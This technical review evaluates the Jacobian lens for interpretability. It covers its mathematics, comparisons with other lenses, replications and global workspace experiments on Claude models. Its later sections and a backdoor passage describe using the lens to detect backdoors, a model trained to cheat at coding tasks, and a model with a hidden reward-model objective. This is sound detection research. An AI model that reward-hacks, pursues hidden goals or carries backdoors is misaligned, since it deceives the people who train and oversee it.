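Normalisation creates a similar problem inside transformers. Each block first rescales the activation to a standard length. Rescaling either $(3, 4)$ or $(6, 8)$ to length 1 gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. Stretching the activation doesn't change the rescaled vector, so the rescaling's Jacobian at $(3, 4)$ multiplied by $(3, 4)$ is exactly zero, even though that vector is not zero.

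An averaged Jacobian can describe the whole map better than the Jacobian at the activation itself, as it does for this rescaling. At $(1, 0)$, the Jacobian keeps only the second entry of a change, and at $(0, 1)$ it keeps only the first. Their average halves both entries, so it turns $(3, 4)$ into $(1.5, 2)$, which has the right direction. Rescaling that to length 1 gives the correct answer.

The objection does not apply to one class of networks, even without averaging. Golden, commenting on *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, notes that if a network uses only ReLUs and linear layers without bias terms, multiplying an input by the network's Jacobian at that input gives exactly the output. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ at $x = 3$, the output and the slope times the input are both 6. With a bias, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 5)$, the output is 1 but the slope times the input is 6. The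 result also requires the Jacobian at each particular input, whereas the lens uses the same average Jacobian for every input.

### Stein's lemma

The best defence of the lens is that the average Jacobian isn't really a local quantity. For normally distributed inputs, Stein's lemma implies that a function's average slope equals the slope of the straight line that fits it best over the whole distribution.

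In one dimension the proof takes a few lines. Let $p$ be the density of $h$, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. If $f(h)p(h)$ vanishes at both extremes, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}f' = \int f'(h)\,p(h)\,dh = -\int f(h)\,p'(h)\,dh.$$

For a normal density, $p'(h) = -p(h)(h-\mu)/\sigma^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}f' = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(h)(h-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f,h)}{\mathrm{Var}(h)},$$

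which is the usual formula for the slope of a least-squares line. Yan and colleagues derive the version for vectors, in which the average Jacobian equals the matrix of the best linear fit.

If the inputs to $\tanh$ are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the average slope is about 0.255. Multiplying that by 3 gives 0.76, which is much closer to the true value of 0.995 than the earlier estimate of 0.030.

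The lemma justifies using the average slope, but not leaving out the constant term. For example, if $f(h) = h^2$ and $h$ is normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, the average slope is 6 and the best linear fit is $6h - 8$.

| $h$ | Actual value | Best linear fit | Average slope times $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 13 | 21 |

Every value in the last column is 8 too high, but the difference between the two inputs is the same as in the best fit. In the lens, the missing constants shift each word's score by a fixed amount, apart from the effect of the final rescaling, so some words may rank too high or too low on every prompt. Comparing two prompts is safer than relying on a single readout, because the shifts largely cancel.

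Real activations don't meet the lemma's conditions. Ostrow and colleagues object that activations are notoriously non-Gaussian, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The average slope can then differ a lot from the slope of the best-fitting line. In the earlier example, inputs fall into two separate groups, and the output is −1 in one and 1 in the other. The average slope is 0, but if the inputs are spread evenly within each group, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.64.

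Yan and colleagues gave an exact formula for this gap and estimated it layer by layer in Qwen3-8B. Both the gap and the error from fitting a straight line to a curved function shrank towards the end of the model. They suggest this is why readouts from early layers are poor.

Stein's lemma also requires the output to depend only on the activation being measured, but the output depends on other activations as well. Suppose the output copies a value $c$ from another position, and the activation $x$ usually equals $c$. A regression of the output on $x$ finds a slope near 1, even though changing $x$ has no effect on the output. Every derivative with respect to $x$ is 0, so the lens correctly measures the effect of $x$ where the regression does not. If Stein's lemma held exactly, the two would agree, and the lens would have no causal advantage over a regression.

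Gurnee and colleagues in effect tried the regression side of the lemma. To read words that span several tokens, such as "blackmail", they built a "template lens" from the average activation just before each word appears, corrected for how activations vary in general. They cite Stein's lemma as the reason this lens should resemble the Jacobian lens. The two performed about equally well on prompts with one-token concepts. But the template lens sometimes showed the final answer too early instead of the intermediate concept, as one might expect from a method that picks up correlations. The lemma thus seems to give a useful approximation of the Jacobian lens, but not an accurate description.

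### Comparison with the logit lens and the tuned lens

Two older methods also turn a middle layer's activation into a ranked list of words. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, which is the same as replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix. The tuned lens trains a linear map and a constant for each layer to match the model's final prediction.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three on six sets of prompts where the model has to work out a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For each prompt, they recorded whether the concept ranked in the top $k$ words at any layer, and summarised the results over many values of $k$.

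| Test | Jacobian lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the known concept | Best on all six sets | Close behind on two sets | Worst overall |
| Changing the answer by a swap | Most often | Less often | Less often |
| Predicting the next token | Worst | Better through most of the model | Best |

On one prompt, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but showed fragments such as "vah" in earlier layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward, with "Mars" only at lower ranks.

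In early layers, the tuned lens applies a linear map that is close to the identity and adds a constant that is the same for every input. Almost all of its advantage over the logit lens comes from that constant.

The Jacobian lens also did better in the causal tests. On prompts that require two steps of reasoning, removing its direction for the intermediate concept changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses. Some of this difference may arise because averaging Jacobians favours directions to which the output is sensitive, and removing any such direction could be disruptive. The swaps are better evidence, because a swap counts as a success only when the model gives the answer that the new concept implies.

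The researchers accept the poor next-token predictions because they want to see the steps that lead to the answer. A lens that showed "red" at every layer would predict well but would not show the intermediate step, Mars. The choice is reasonable, but it gives up comparison with the model's output, which is easy to check on any text. Without that check, researchers have to rely on prompts where the intermediate concept is already known. The recovery score also counts only hits, so a lens could score well while showing many irrelevant words.

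### Replications and new variants since July 2026

Most replications on other models favour the Jacobian lens over the logit lens, though several are small. *J-Space* tried both on the spider prompt with Gemma-3-4b, an open Google model with 34 layers. The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to 24. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial chapter, reports that a separately fitted Jacobian lens beat the logit lens on all six original sets of test prompts. It scored 0.781 on the typo prompts, compared with 0.432 for the logit lens.

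*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to look for prompts where Minerva-7B suppresses stored knowledge. The Jacobian lens identified 25 prompts, including all 21 that the logit lens identified. The difference isn't statistically significant, because if each of the four disagreements were equally likely to favor either lens, all four would favor the same one an eighth of the time. From 64% of the model's depth onward, the two lenses were almost indistinguishable.

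The clearest negative result is *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, in which the Jacobian lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Correcting for a bias towards common words didn't change the comparison. This contradicts the original findings only if the score measures how well the lens recovers intermediate concepts, because Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next token.

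Fitting the lens is feasible even for very large models. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* documents a lens for an open model with about 950 billion parameters, fitted on 250 prompts. Processing 64 output dimensions at a time reduced the number of backward passes per prompt from 6,144 to 96. This does not show that the lens's readouts are any good.

Petrowitsch and colleagues used the lens to look for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. They compared the weights of a backdoored model with those of the original, extracted the directions that had changed most, and decoded them into words. In 10 of 12 settings, the word that named the backdoor had a better median rank across layers with the Jacobian lens than with the logit lens. But the Jacobian lens also raised the ranks of the same unrelated words in many layers, so combining the layers rarely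 improved the result.

Researchers have since proposed changes to the Jacobian itself. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* alters the backward pass in ways that bring slope times input closer to the actual output:

- It treats the factor in the main normalisation steps as a constant. For $(3, 4)$, this gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of zero.
- It treats the gate in an activation function as a constant, as the detached Jacobian does.
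- It splits the credit for a product between its two factors. For $xy$ at $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, multiplying each slope by its input and adding gives 12, twice the true value, and halving each share gives 6.

These changes address the objection about multiplying the whole activation, at least before averaging, but the matrix no longer gives the exact response to a small change in the activation. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, which provides matched pairs of the two lenses, reports cleaner readouts in early layers.

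The J++-lens of Ayonrinde and Lindsey, which Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested, combines a modified backward pass of this kind with a different average. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and adds the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. The weights are fitted to recover known intermediate concepts on a set of labelled tasks. In the backdoor study, the J++-lens ranked the target word higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings, and put it in the top ten in 11. The labelled tasks had nothing to do with backdoors, so the improvement isn't just a result of fitting the weights to the test.

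Clustering could stop opposite slopes from cancelling, but the J++-lens would still end up with one matrix per layer for all contexts. For $y = sx$, clustering could separate the contexts where the slope is +1 from those where it is −1, and a negative weight on the second group would prevent the cancellation. Any nonzero slope the resulting matrix assigns to $x$ would still have the wrong sign in half of the contexts. Getting both slopes right would require keeping the matrices separate and choosing between them according to the context.

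## Testing a claim about how the whole computation is organised

The hypothesis that a language model has a global workspace combines at least four claims: many processes read the same content, the workspace holds only a limited amount of content at once, flexible tasks need that content, and routine tasks don't. Any of these could be true while the others are false. For example, hundreds of components might read the same directions without any limit on how many concepts are active together. Derivatives provide some evidence about each claim, but not enough to settle any of them.

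| Claim | What a derivative contributes | What takes a large intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Many processes read the same content | How strongly the output responds to a direction, on average | Whether replacing one vector changes the answers to many different questions in the right way |
| Capacity is limited | A set of directions to count | Whether putting one concept in pushes another out |
| Flexible tasks need the content | A sign that small changes in it affect the answer | Whether the task fails without it |
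| Routine tasks don't need it | A slope near 0, which could be saturation | Whether the task survives its removal or replacement |

### Swapping an unspoken step

Most of the evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes from swaps. To swap "spider" for "ant", the researchers approximate the activation as closely as possible by $c_s v_s + c_t v_t$, where $v_s$ and $v_t$ are the J-lens vectors for the two words. They then swap the two coefficients and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

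Inner products alone can't show how much of each concept an activation contains, because J-lens vectors overlap. Suppose the "spider" vector is $v_s = (1, 0)$, the other concept's vector is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $3\,v_s + 0.5\,v_t = (3.3, 0.4)$. The activation is mostly "spider", but its inner products with the two vectors are 3.3 and 2.3, which suggests that both concepts are strongly present. Swapping the coefficients gives $0.5\,v_s + 3\,v_t = (2.3, 2.4)$.

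The researchers tried this on 50 prompts that require two steps, like the one about the animal that spins webs. They picked each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate concept, and counted a swap as successful only if the answer implied by the replacement became the model's top choice. Swaps succeeded on 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This is good evidence that later layers use the intermediate concept in their computation.

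A swap could still succeed without the model taking a second step. If the vector for "France" contained some of the vector for "Paris", swapping France for China would also swap in some Beijing. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate concept or the answer itself at different depths. If swapping the intermediate concept worked only by bringing in part of the answer, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier (the median over successful trials).

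In his commentary for Anthropic's collection, Nanda considers a subtler version of this objection. The model might work out "something French" and "a capital city" in parallel and add the two to get Paris, with no intermediate step. He thinks this is unlikely in Claude, because swapping the intermediate worked much better in the middle layers than swapping the answer. If both words only expressed a general Frenchness, the two swaps should have worked about equally well.

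Other swaps are harder to explain away. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned the rhyme "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the ending to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another prompt, Claude had to repeat its last choice if the outcome had made it happy and switch if the outcome had made it sad. Swapping the directions for repeating and switching reversed its choice in both cases. Nanda finds this example especially convincing because the lens detected the chosen strategy at a full stop, where representing it has no obvious use for predicting the next token.

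### The part of a representation that does the work

These swaps show that J-lens vectors matter, but other directions that represent the same concepts might matter as much. To test this, the researchers built representations of the intermediate concepts without using the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the activations over prompts that imply China in different ways and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average across all the intermediate concepts. They split the result into a J-space component, made from 25 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space component typically accounted for only 10% to 15% of the variance. They then repeated the swaps on 90 prompts, using each part separately.

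| What they swapped | Trials that gave the new answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space component | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

For the last row, the researchers made the swap but held the coordinates for the original concept at their ordinary values. The fall from 28% to 6% suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly by making later layers write the new concept into the J-space.

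Part of this result follows from how the lens works. If the output responds to only some directions, the part of any representation along those directions will produce most of the effect, however the model is organised. The last row is stronger evidence because it concerns the route the effect takes. But holding 25 words fixed may hold back more than the intermediate concept. If the words for France included "Paris", the edit would hold part of the original answer in place on a question about the capital.

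### One swap for sixteen functions

A workspace should let many processes read the same content, so a single swap should work whichever task the model uses the concept for. The researchers wrote prompts that apply different functions to the same argument, such as the capital, main language and continent of France. When they applied the same France-to-China swap to each prompt, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

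The full test had four categories (countries, months, animals and number words) with four functions each. Each category also had four arguments, which gave 12 ordered pairs per category, such as France to China, and 192 trials in all. The swap produced the right answer in 76 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101, or 53%.

The totals don't show how often the same swap worked for every function. Each of the 48 swaps was tried on four functions. Nineteen swaps that worked on all four would give 76 successes, but so would 38 swaps that worked on only two each. The first pattern would suggest content available to every process, and the second, several processes with partly separate inputs. Because the broadcast claim is about how the successes are grouped, the number of swaps that worked on all four functions would be more informative than the overall success rate.

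Swaps failed most often when the original concept's J-lens vector was only weakly active. Countries had the strongest activity and the most reliable swaps, while number words had the weakest activity and did poorly. The researchers suggest that Claude may handle small numbers outside the workspace, which would limit the claim about the model. Alternatively, it may represent them in directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't match, which would be a limitation of the lens.

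The doubled edit doesn't distinguish between these. Nanda points out that removing a J-lens vector removes only a fraction of the concept, which is a reason to overshoot, but overshooting also magnifies any error in the vector.

### Removing the J-space from fourteen tasks

If flexible tasks need the J-space and routine ones don't, removing it should damage only the flexible ones. The researchers found the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers, and removed the activation's component along each vector. They left out vectors for words among the ten most likely next tokens in the ordinary run, to disturb the reasoning and not the immediate output. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

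Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on the two-hop prompts from near perfect to near zero. On ordinary documents, most next-token predictions changed much less. Where they changed, the model often stayed fluent but lost something it had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. The researchers then tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks.

| Effect of ablation | Tasks |
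|---|---|
| Almost none, even when heavy | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU), odd one out, finding an answer in a passage (SQuAD), classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) |
| Performance well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a Caesar cipher, analogies, summaries, trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-hop questions, translation, sonnets |
| Large when the model answers directly, much smaller when it writes out its working | School mathematics problems (GSM8K), counted as two tasks |

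Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can still parse, classify and extract text without its J-space, but does poorly at generating content that depends on an inference. The mathematics results fit this well, because a model that writes out its intermediate results has less need to hold them internally.

The format of the answers could explain much of the rest. In the tasks that survived the ablation, the model generally answers with a label or something the prompt supplies, whereas in those that suffered it has to come up with its own words. J-lens vectors are directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, and the researchers exempted only likely next tokens from the ablation, so it may have impaired the model's ability to produce a word a little later. The trivia result also suggests this, since the researchers elsewhere list one-step factual recall among the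 automatic tasks. An easy test would be to ask the same trivia questions with and without four answer options. If the model did well only with the options, it would still have the knowledge but have trouble producing the answer.

The claim that routine tasks don't need the J-space also risks being circular. The researchers suggest that one could define a task as automatic if the model can still do it after losing the J-space. Under that definition, the claim is true whatever the model does. Testing it requires sorting the tasks first, and the researchers concede that they have no general way to predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

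A control for ablating the J-space should change the activation by a similar amount. Ten random directions in an activation with 4,096 entries carry about 0.24% of its squared length on average, and the ten most active J-lens vectors probably carry much more. Removing random directions therefore tests little more than whether a tiny edit is harmless. The researchers used a better control when they studied how models describe experience. Ablating the J-space in the first third of the workspace layers made the descriptions detached and mechanical, while other perturbations of the same size left them close to normal. The change also appeared when the model described another person's experience, so it wasn't specific to reports about itself.

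### Changing the task and keeping the content

A cleaner test of flexible use keeps the concept the same and changes only what the model has to do with it. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes such an experiment, which the Anthropic team ran after Dehaene and Naccache suggested the approach. Claude read a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the J-lens vector for France from the early workspace layers left Claude's ability to name the implied country almost intact, but made it wrongly answer "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing the vector from the late workspace layers made Claude less likely to say "France" under either instruction.

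The early result is hard to attribute to general damage or to trouble producing words, because Claude could still name France. It also fits studies in which people need conscious control to override an automatic response. But it concerns only one kind of task, and the late result shows that J-lens vectors from different layers can have different functions.

Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test based on conditioning experiments, in which people and animals appear to need conscious access to link two events separated by a gap. In the version for Claude, the first word of a list determines the last, with a varying number of unrelated words in between. For example, a list that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, ablating the J-space made Claude worse at completing the list when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent.

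The most direct evidence about routine tasks comes from swapping Spanish for French in the J-space. The swap changed Claude's answers to questions about a Spanish passage, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. This shows that continuation doesn't need the J-space vector for Spanish. Continuation might still draw on the language in some other form, possibly from a shared store, because the swap leaves most of the activation unchanged.

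### How much fits at once

The figures of about 25 active vectors and at most 10% of the variance describe how the lens decomposes an activation. They don't directly measure how many separate things the model can keep available, because several vectors may represent one idea, and a component with little variance can still distinguish a huge number of states.

The researchers gave Claude long lists of words and checked at each comma which of them ranked in the lens's top 25 at any workspace layer. With unrelated words, only about six that Claude had already read made the top 25 at a time, and only one or two at any single layer. Older words dropped out as new ones arrived. With 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared after Claude had read only the first few. The lens was evidently picking up the category, which it could show only as many individual words. When the list changed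 from animals to colours, the animals mostly disappeared after Claude read one colour.

Dehaene and Naccache had worried that 25 was far above the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. They take the list results as a sign that the J-space holds a small number of coherent ideas. Butlin and colleagues are more cautious, because the lens will miss any concepts in the model's true workspace that lack single-word names, so the real capacity could be larger than the count.

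A readout also can't show whether concepts compete, and a limit is a bottleneck only if they do. The model may no longer need "shark" once it reaches later items in the list. Testing for competition means forcing in a second concept and measuring whether the first loses its effect. Dehaene and Naccache suggested a related test, in which the model has to do two things at once. Claude could hold two concepts in mind at the same position, but had difficulty solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while holding an unrelated concept. They describe the loss of performance as moderate and say it's unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

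Even if concepts do compete, the cause might be the rescaling at the start of each transformer block rather than a workspace. If an activation consists of $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length, rescaling the total to length 1 leaves each with a length of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.5 for four vectors and 0.2 for 25. Each concept gets weaker as others are added, and this would happen with any directions. To show that the J-space has its own bottleneck, a researcher would have to find that J-lens vectors interfere with one another more than other vectors of the same size do.

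### Amplification in the MLP blocks

The researchers also looked for broadcast in the model's weights. They passed a vector of length 1 through the next layer's MLP block and divided the length of the output by the median for random directions to get the vector's gain. The gain of J-lens vectors was about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the workspace layers, and fell again near the end. For comparison, the directions in which individual MLP neurons write their output had a gain near 1 throughout.

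The researchers repeated the measurement with features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of directions. For each feature, they measured how sharply its lens scores peaked on a few words, which indicates how closely it aligns with the J-space. The most closely aligned features had the highest gain, and the least aligned half stayed near the baseline. In the early workspace layers, the most aligned 1% had a higher gain than the J-lens vectors. The researchers suggest that these features are closer to the model's real workspace directions because they don't have to correspond to single words.

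This measurement benefits from using a full-sized input, but the input is artificial. In normal use, an MLP block receives a direction mixed with everything else in the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that the gain could then differ.

### Heads that copy J-space content

Content can reach later positions only through attention heads. When a head attends to an earlier position, it multiplies the activation there by a fixed matrix, $W_{OV}$, and adds the weighted result to the current position. The researchers scored each head in the workspace layers in two ways:

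- **Gain:** how much the matrix lengthens J-lens vectors compared with random directions.
- **Label preservation:** whether the output for a J-lens vector, such as the one for "spider", resembles that vector more than it resembles the others.

They called the top 1% of heads on the two scores combined "broadcast heads", then selected the top heads for other sets of directions in the same way. The heads selected for J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both measures than those selected for any other set.

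They then removed the broadcast heads' output at every position. As a control, they removed five random sets of heads, matched in number and layer.

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the lens's top 25 words that stayed in the top 25, at the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Positions where the top next-token prediction changed | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | Slightly above 0.54 |

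In the last row, the researchers had added a concept's J-lens vector while Claude read the user's message, then asked Claude whether it detected an injected thought. Correct reports collapsed while ordinary prediction changed only slightly, which is good evidence that these heads carry the content from the message to the report. Reporting is only one use, though, and broadcast would require the same heads to supply many. Removing them on the sixteen-function prompts could test this.

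### High gain with only one reader

Butlin and colleagues point out a possible selection effect in the evidence for broadcast. The lens finds directions with large average effects on the output. Such directions should also tend to have large effects inside the network, even if each direction produces them differently.

A small example, which is an illustration and not a finding about Claude, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose an activation has 100 entries and 100 separate processes each read one of them. The first process multiplies its entry by 10 and the others pass theirs on unchanged, so the Jacobian is

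$$J = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1, \ldots, 1).$$

The output adds up the results with equal weights. It is therefore most sensitive to the direction $(10, 1, \ldots, 1)$, which is the one a Jacobian lens would select. Scaled to length 1, this vector has a first entry of 0.709 and 99 entries of 0.0709. Multiplying it by $J$ gives a vector of length

$$\sqrt{7.09^2 + 99 \times 0.0709^2} \approx 7.1.$$

For random directions of length 1, the root-mean-square gain is $\sqrt{(100 + 99)/100} \approx 1.4$. The median gain is about 1.2, so under the researchers' normalisation, the selected direction would have a gain of nearly 6.

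Yet almost nothing is broadcast in this system. The first process accounts for 99% of the squared response to the selected direction. If $r_i$ is the response of process $i$, one can estimate how many processes effectively respond with

$$N = \frac{\left(\sum_i r_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i r_i^4}.$$

If all 100 processes responded equally, $N$ would be 100, but here it is 1.02. Gain measures the total strength of the response, while broadcast refers to how many processes share it.

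The researchers found some evidence of breadth in a separate analysis, where directions aligned with the J-space connected to more MLP neurons and did so more strongly. This counts against the extreme case in the example, but it doesn't show that the directions connect to many different processes, because a thousand neurons might all help with the same function, such as producing a particular word.

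### Which controls answer the objection

The experiments on gain and broadcast heads include several controls, which deal with different worries.

| Control | What it helps to rule out | Does it answer the selection effect? |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors after a random rotation (heads only) | That the angles between the vectors produce the result by themselves | No, because rotation also removes the sensitivity the lens selected for |
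| Output directions of MLP neurons | That the network amplifies everything it writes | No, because nobody selected them for a large effect on the output |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | That the result is peculiar to vectors built from Jacobians | In part |
| Random heads from the same layers | That losing any heads would do the same damage | No, because the broadcast heads were the strongest copiers |

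In the 100-entry example, a random rotation would turn the selected vector into a random direction, whose gain is typically 1.2. The comparison would then appear to strongly support broadcast, even though the system has no broadcast.

The sparse-autoencoder features are the most useful of these controls because the autoencoder learned them without any Jacobians. They show that high gain isn't confined to vectors constructed with the lens. But the researchers sorted the features by their alignment with the J-space, so the comparison still selects features using Jacobians. A stronger comparison would match features for their total effect on the output and test whether those aligned with the J-space reach more processes.

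A better rotation control would rotate the unembedding vectors first and then apply the averaged Jacobian, instead of rotating the finished J-lens vectors. The resulting directions would be biased towards sensitive directions, as the J-lens vectors are, but wouldn't correspond to words. In the example, half of them would have a gain above 5.7. If such vectors also had a gain of about 10 in Claude, the amplification would not depend on whether the model can put a concept into words.

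The natural control for the heads would be to remove others that copy a different set of directions equally well. Butlin and colleagues add that the published scores are averages, so each head might copy only part of the J-space, or copy it imperfectly. They would find the case for a unified stream more convincing if some heads copied the J-space more completely.

Swaps are less vulnerable to the selection effect, because a swap succeeds only if it produces a specific answer. The sixteen-function experiment is therefore better evidence of broadcast than a gain of 10, even though most of its swaps failed.

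### Ignition, recurrence and modules

In the neuroscientific theory, content enters the workspace through ignition. About a quarter of a second after a stimulus, activity either dies away or suddenly amplifies itself and spreads across the brain. At the threshold, the same stimulus can do either on different trials. When Dehaene and Naccache first drafted their commentary, they thought the Anthropic team had not yet shown anything like this. The team then added the experiment with mixtures of two countries, in which middle and late layers settled sharply on one country.

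The two neuroscientists count this as progress towards showing ignition. But the activation as a whole also switched sharply, and the J-space developed the switch only somewhat sooner, so the switch may be a general property of the middle layers. The neuroscientists propose a more demanding test in a model that accepts images, which would vary a picture's contrast and check whether early layers respond gradually while the J-space switches on at a threshold.

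Recurrence is a bigger difference. The brain keeps content in the workspace by passing signals back and forth between regions, whereas a transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last. A transformer also has no activity between inputs, so it can't reproduce the resting patterns that change in sleep and under anaesthesia. Dehaene and Naccache see two partial substitutes for recurrence. Successive layers can carry out successive steps, and a model reads its own output back in as it generates text. They still consider the J-space a landmark finding for consciousness research, partly because it emerged in training without anyone designing it.

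Butlin and colleagues set out four conditions for the workspace of the original theory: specialised modules working in parallel, a bottleneck between them, broadcast to all modules, and selection of new content that depends on what the workspace already contains. The Anthropic team acknowledge that they didn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate modules. Without modules, it's unclear what "global" broadcast would mean, because there is no defined set of recipients to check. The team also don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so it's also unclear whether its contents form a unified stream.

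### A simpler explanation and a mixed replication

Nanda accepts the evidence for a "cognitive space" that stores intermediate results, but explains it without a global workspace. Any model that solves a problem in several steps has to store the result of one step until the next can use it, and it can do this in the residual stream. If many circuits produce and use the same concept, it's efficient for them to share one direction for it. He expects concepts that only one circuit produces and only one uses to have private directions.

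The shared working memory account predicts successful two-hop swaps and some reuse across functions. It also predicts the order in which intermediate results appeared in the lens rankings when Opus 4.5 calculated $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$. First came 21, then 42 about eight percentage points deeper into the model, and 49 only in the final layers. The account doesn't require limited capacity, competition for entry or a common mechanism of selection. Evidence on those points could favour a workspace over a shared working memory, but at present it's the weakest part of the case for a workspace.

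Nanda also tried to replicate the findings with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, using an advance draft of the paper and an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They fitted the lens on 25 prompts and had to write new test sets suited to a weaker model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the word that the model reports | Weak positive effect |
| Comparing J-lens vectors between layers, which gave clear early, middle and late blocks in Claude | Similar but less clean, with two or three overlapping bands in the middle |
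| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Multilingual and typo prompts | Replicated |
| Association prompts | Low scores, though Nanda counts it as a success because related words ranked high |
| Two-hop facts | Some effect, but swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. That seems fair for the claim that the lens can find concepts the model is using, but much less so for the claim about multi-step reasoning. The two-hop result is what we would expect if the vector for France worked because it contained some of the vector for Paris. The comparison of depths was meant to rule out that explanation in Claude. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy and relied on pairs like France and Paris, which may be linearly related. He suggests that experimental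 error or the model's weaker abilities may explain the failures on poetry and arithmetic.

These explanations are reasonable but untested. The replications of the lens on other open models described earlier don't test them, since they mostly checked whether the lens recovers the right words. A useful next step would be to repeat the two-hop swaps on an open model with harder questions, choosing pairs in which the vector for the intermediate concept overlaps little with the vector for the answer.

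## Measuring false alarms and misses

A readout gives a false alarm when it shows a concept the model isn't using, and a miss when it fails to show one the model is using. To measure how often each happens, researchers need cases where they already know whether the model is using the concept. The hit rate is the share of cases with the concept in which the method finds it. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without the concept in which the method reports it. Researchers can't calculate either rate from a collection of striking readouts, because it leaves out the cases where nothing appeared and the harmless cases where the same words appeared.

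### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can be surest of what a network computes when they write the computation themselves. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind researchers presented in 2023, turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer that runs it. Each variable in the program has known directions in the residual stream, so researchers can check whether a method identifies the variables that matter. The three-unit adder in the introduction is also a network of this kind. Its first unit holds a sum that does not affect the output, so identifying this unit as important would be a false alarm.

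Failure on a compiled network is strong evidence against a sensitivity measurement because the problem is so easy, but success is weaker evidence in its favor. A compiled network represents its variables in separate directions and has few redundant ways to compute the answer. Trained networks represent many concepts in overlapping directions and often perform the same computation in several places, which makes it easier for a derivative to miss an effect.

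InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, trains transformers to contain a known circuit, which brings their weights closer to those of ordinary models. The training rewards a transformer when swapping activations inside the circuit changes the output as the design predicts, and penalises it when changes outside the circuit have any effect. MIB, a larger 2025 benchmark, also includes ordinary language models, and attribution methods were among the best at locating circuits in it. Because nobody knows the true circuit of an ordinary model, MIB scores a proposed circuit in these models by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the model. A circuit can score well even if it omits a backup route that the model would use in other circumstances.

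None of these networks has anything like a hidden motive, so researchers also train language models to have one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests the Jacobian lens on two cases. In one, MacDiarmid and colleagues had trained a model on synthetic documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks, then on coding tasks where it learned to cheat. Later safety training removed only part of the problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave each version of the model 40 ordinary coding prompts, made its answers begin with "I", and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the lens's top ten. These words were common in all three altered versions and almost absent from a baseline.

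The other model, from Marks and colleagues, had a hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared in the lens's top 25, even on prompts unrelated to either. The lens showed neither word for the baseline on any prompt, and the logit lens showed neither for the altered model.

Those results include hits and no false alarms, but they come from two families of altered models and their baselines, and 40 prompts to the same model are not independent tests. In the cheating model, the suspicious words were already common after training on the synthetic documents, before reinforcement learning had rewarded any cheating, so the lens might have been picking up the effects of training on text about cheating. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda is very impressed by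 the reward-model result because the hidden aim had taken many researchers a while to find. He also warns that such training may leave a model thinking about its narrow subject all the time, which would make the aim easier to detect than one that arose on its own.

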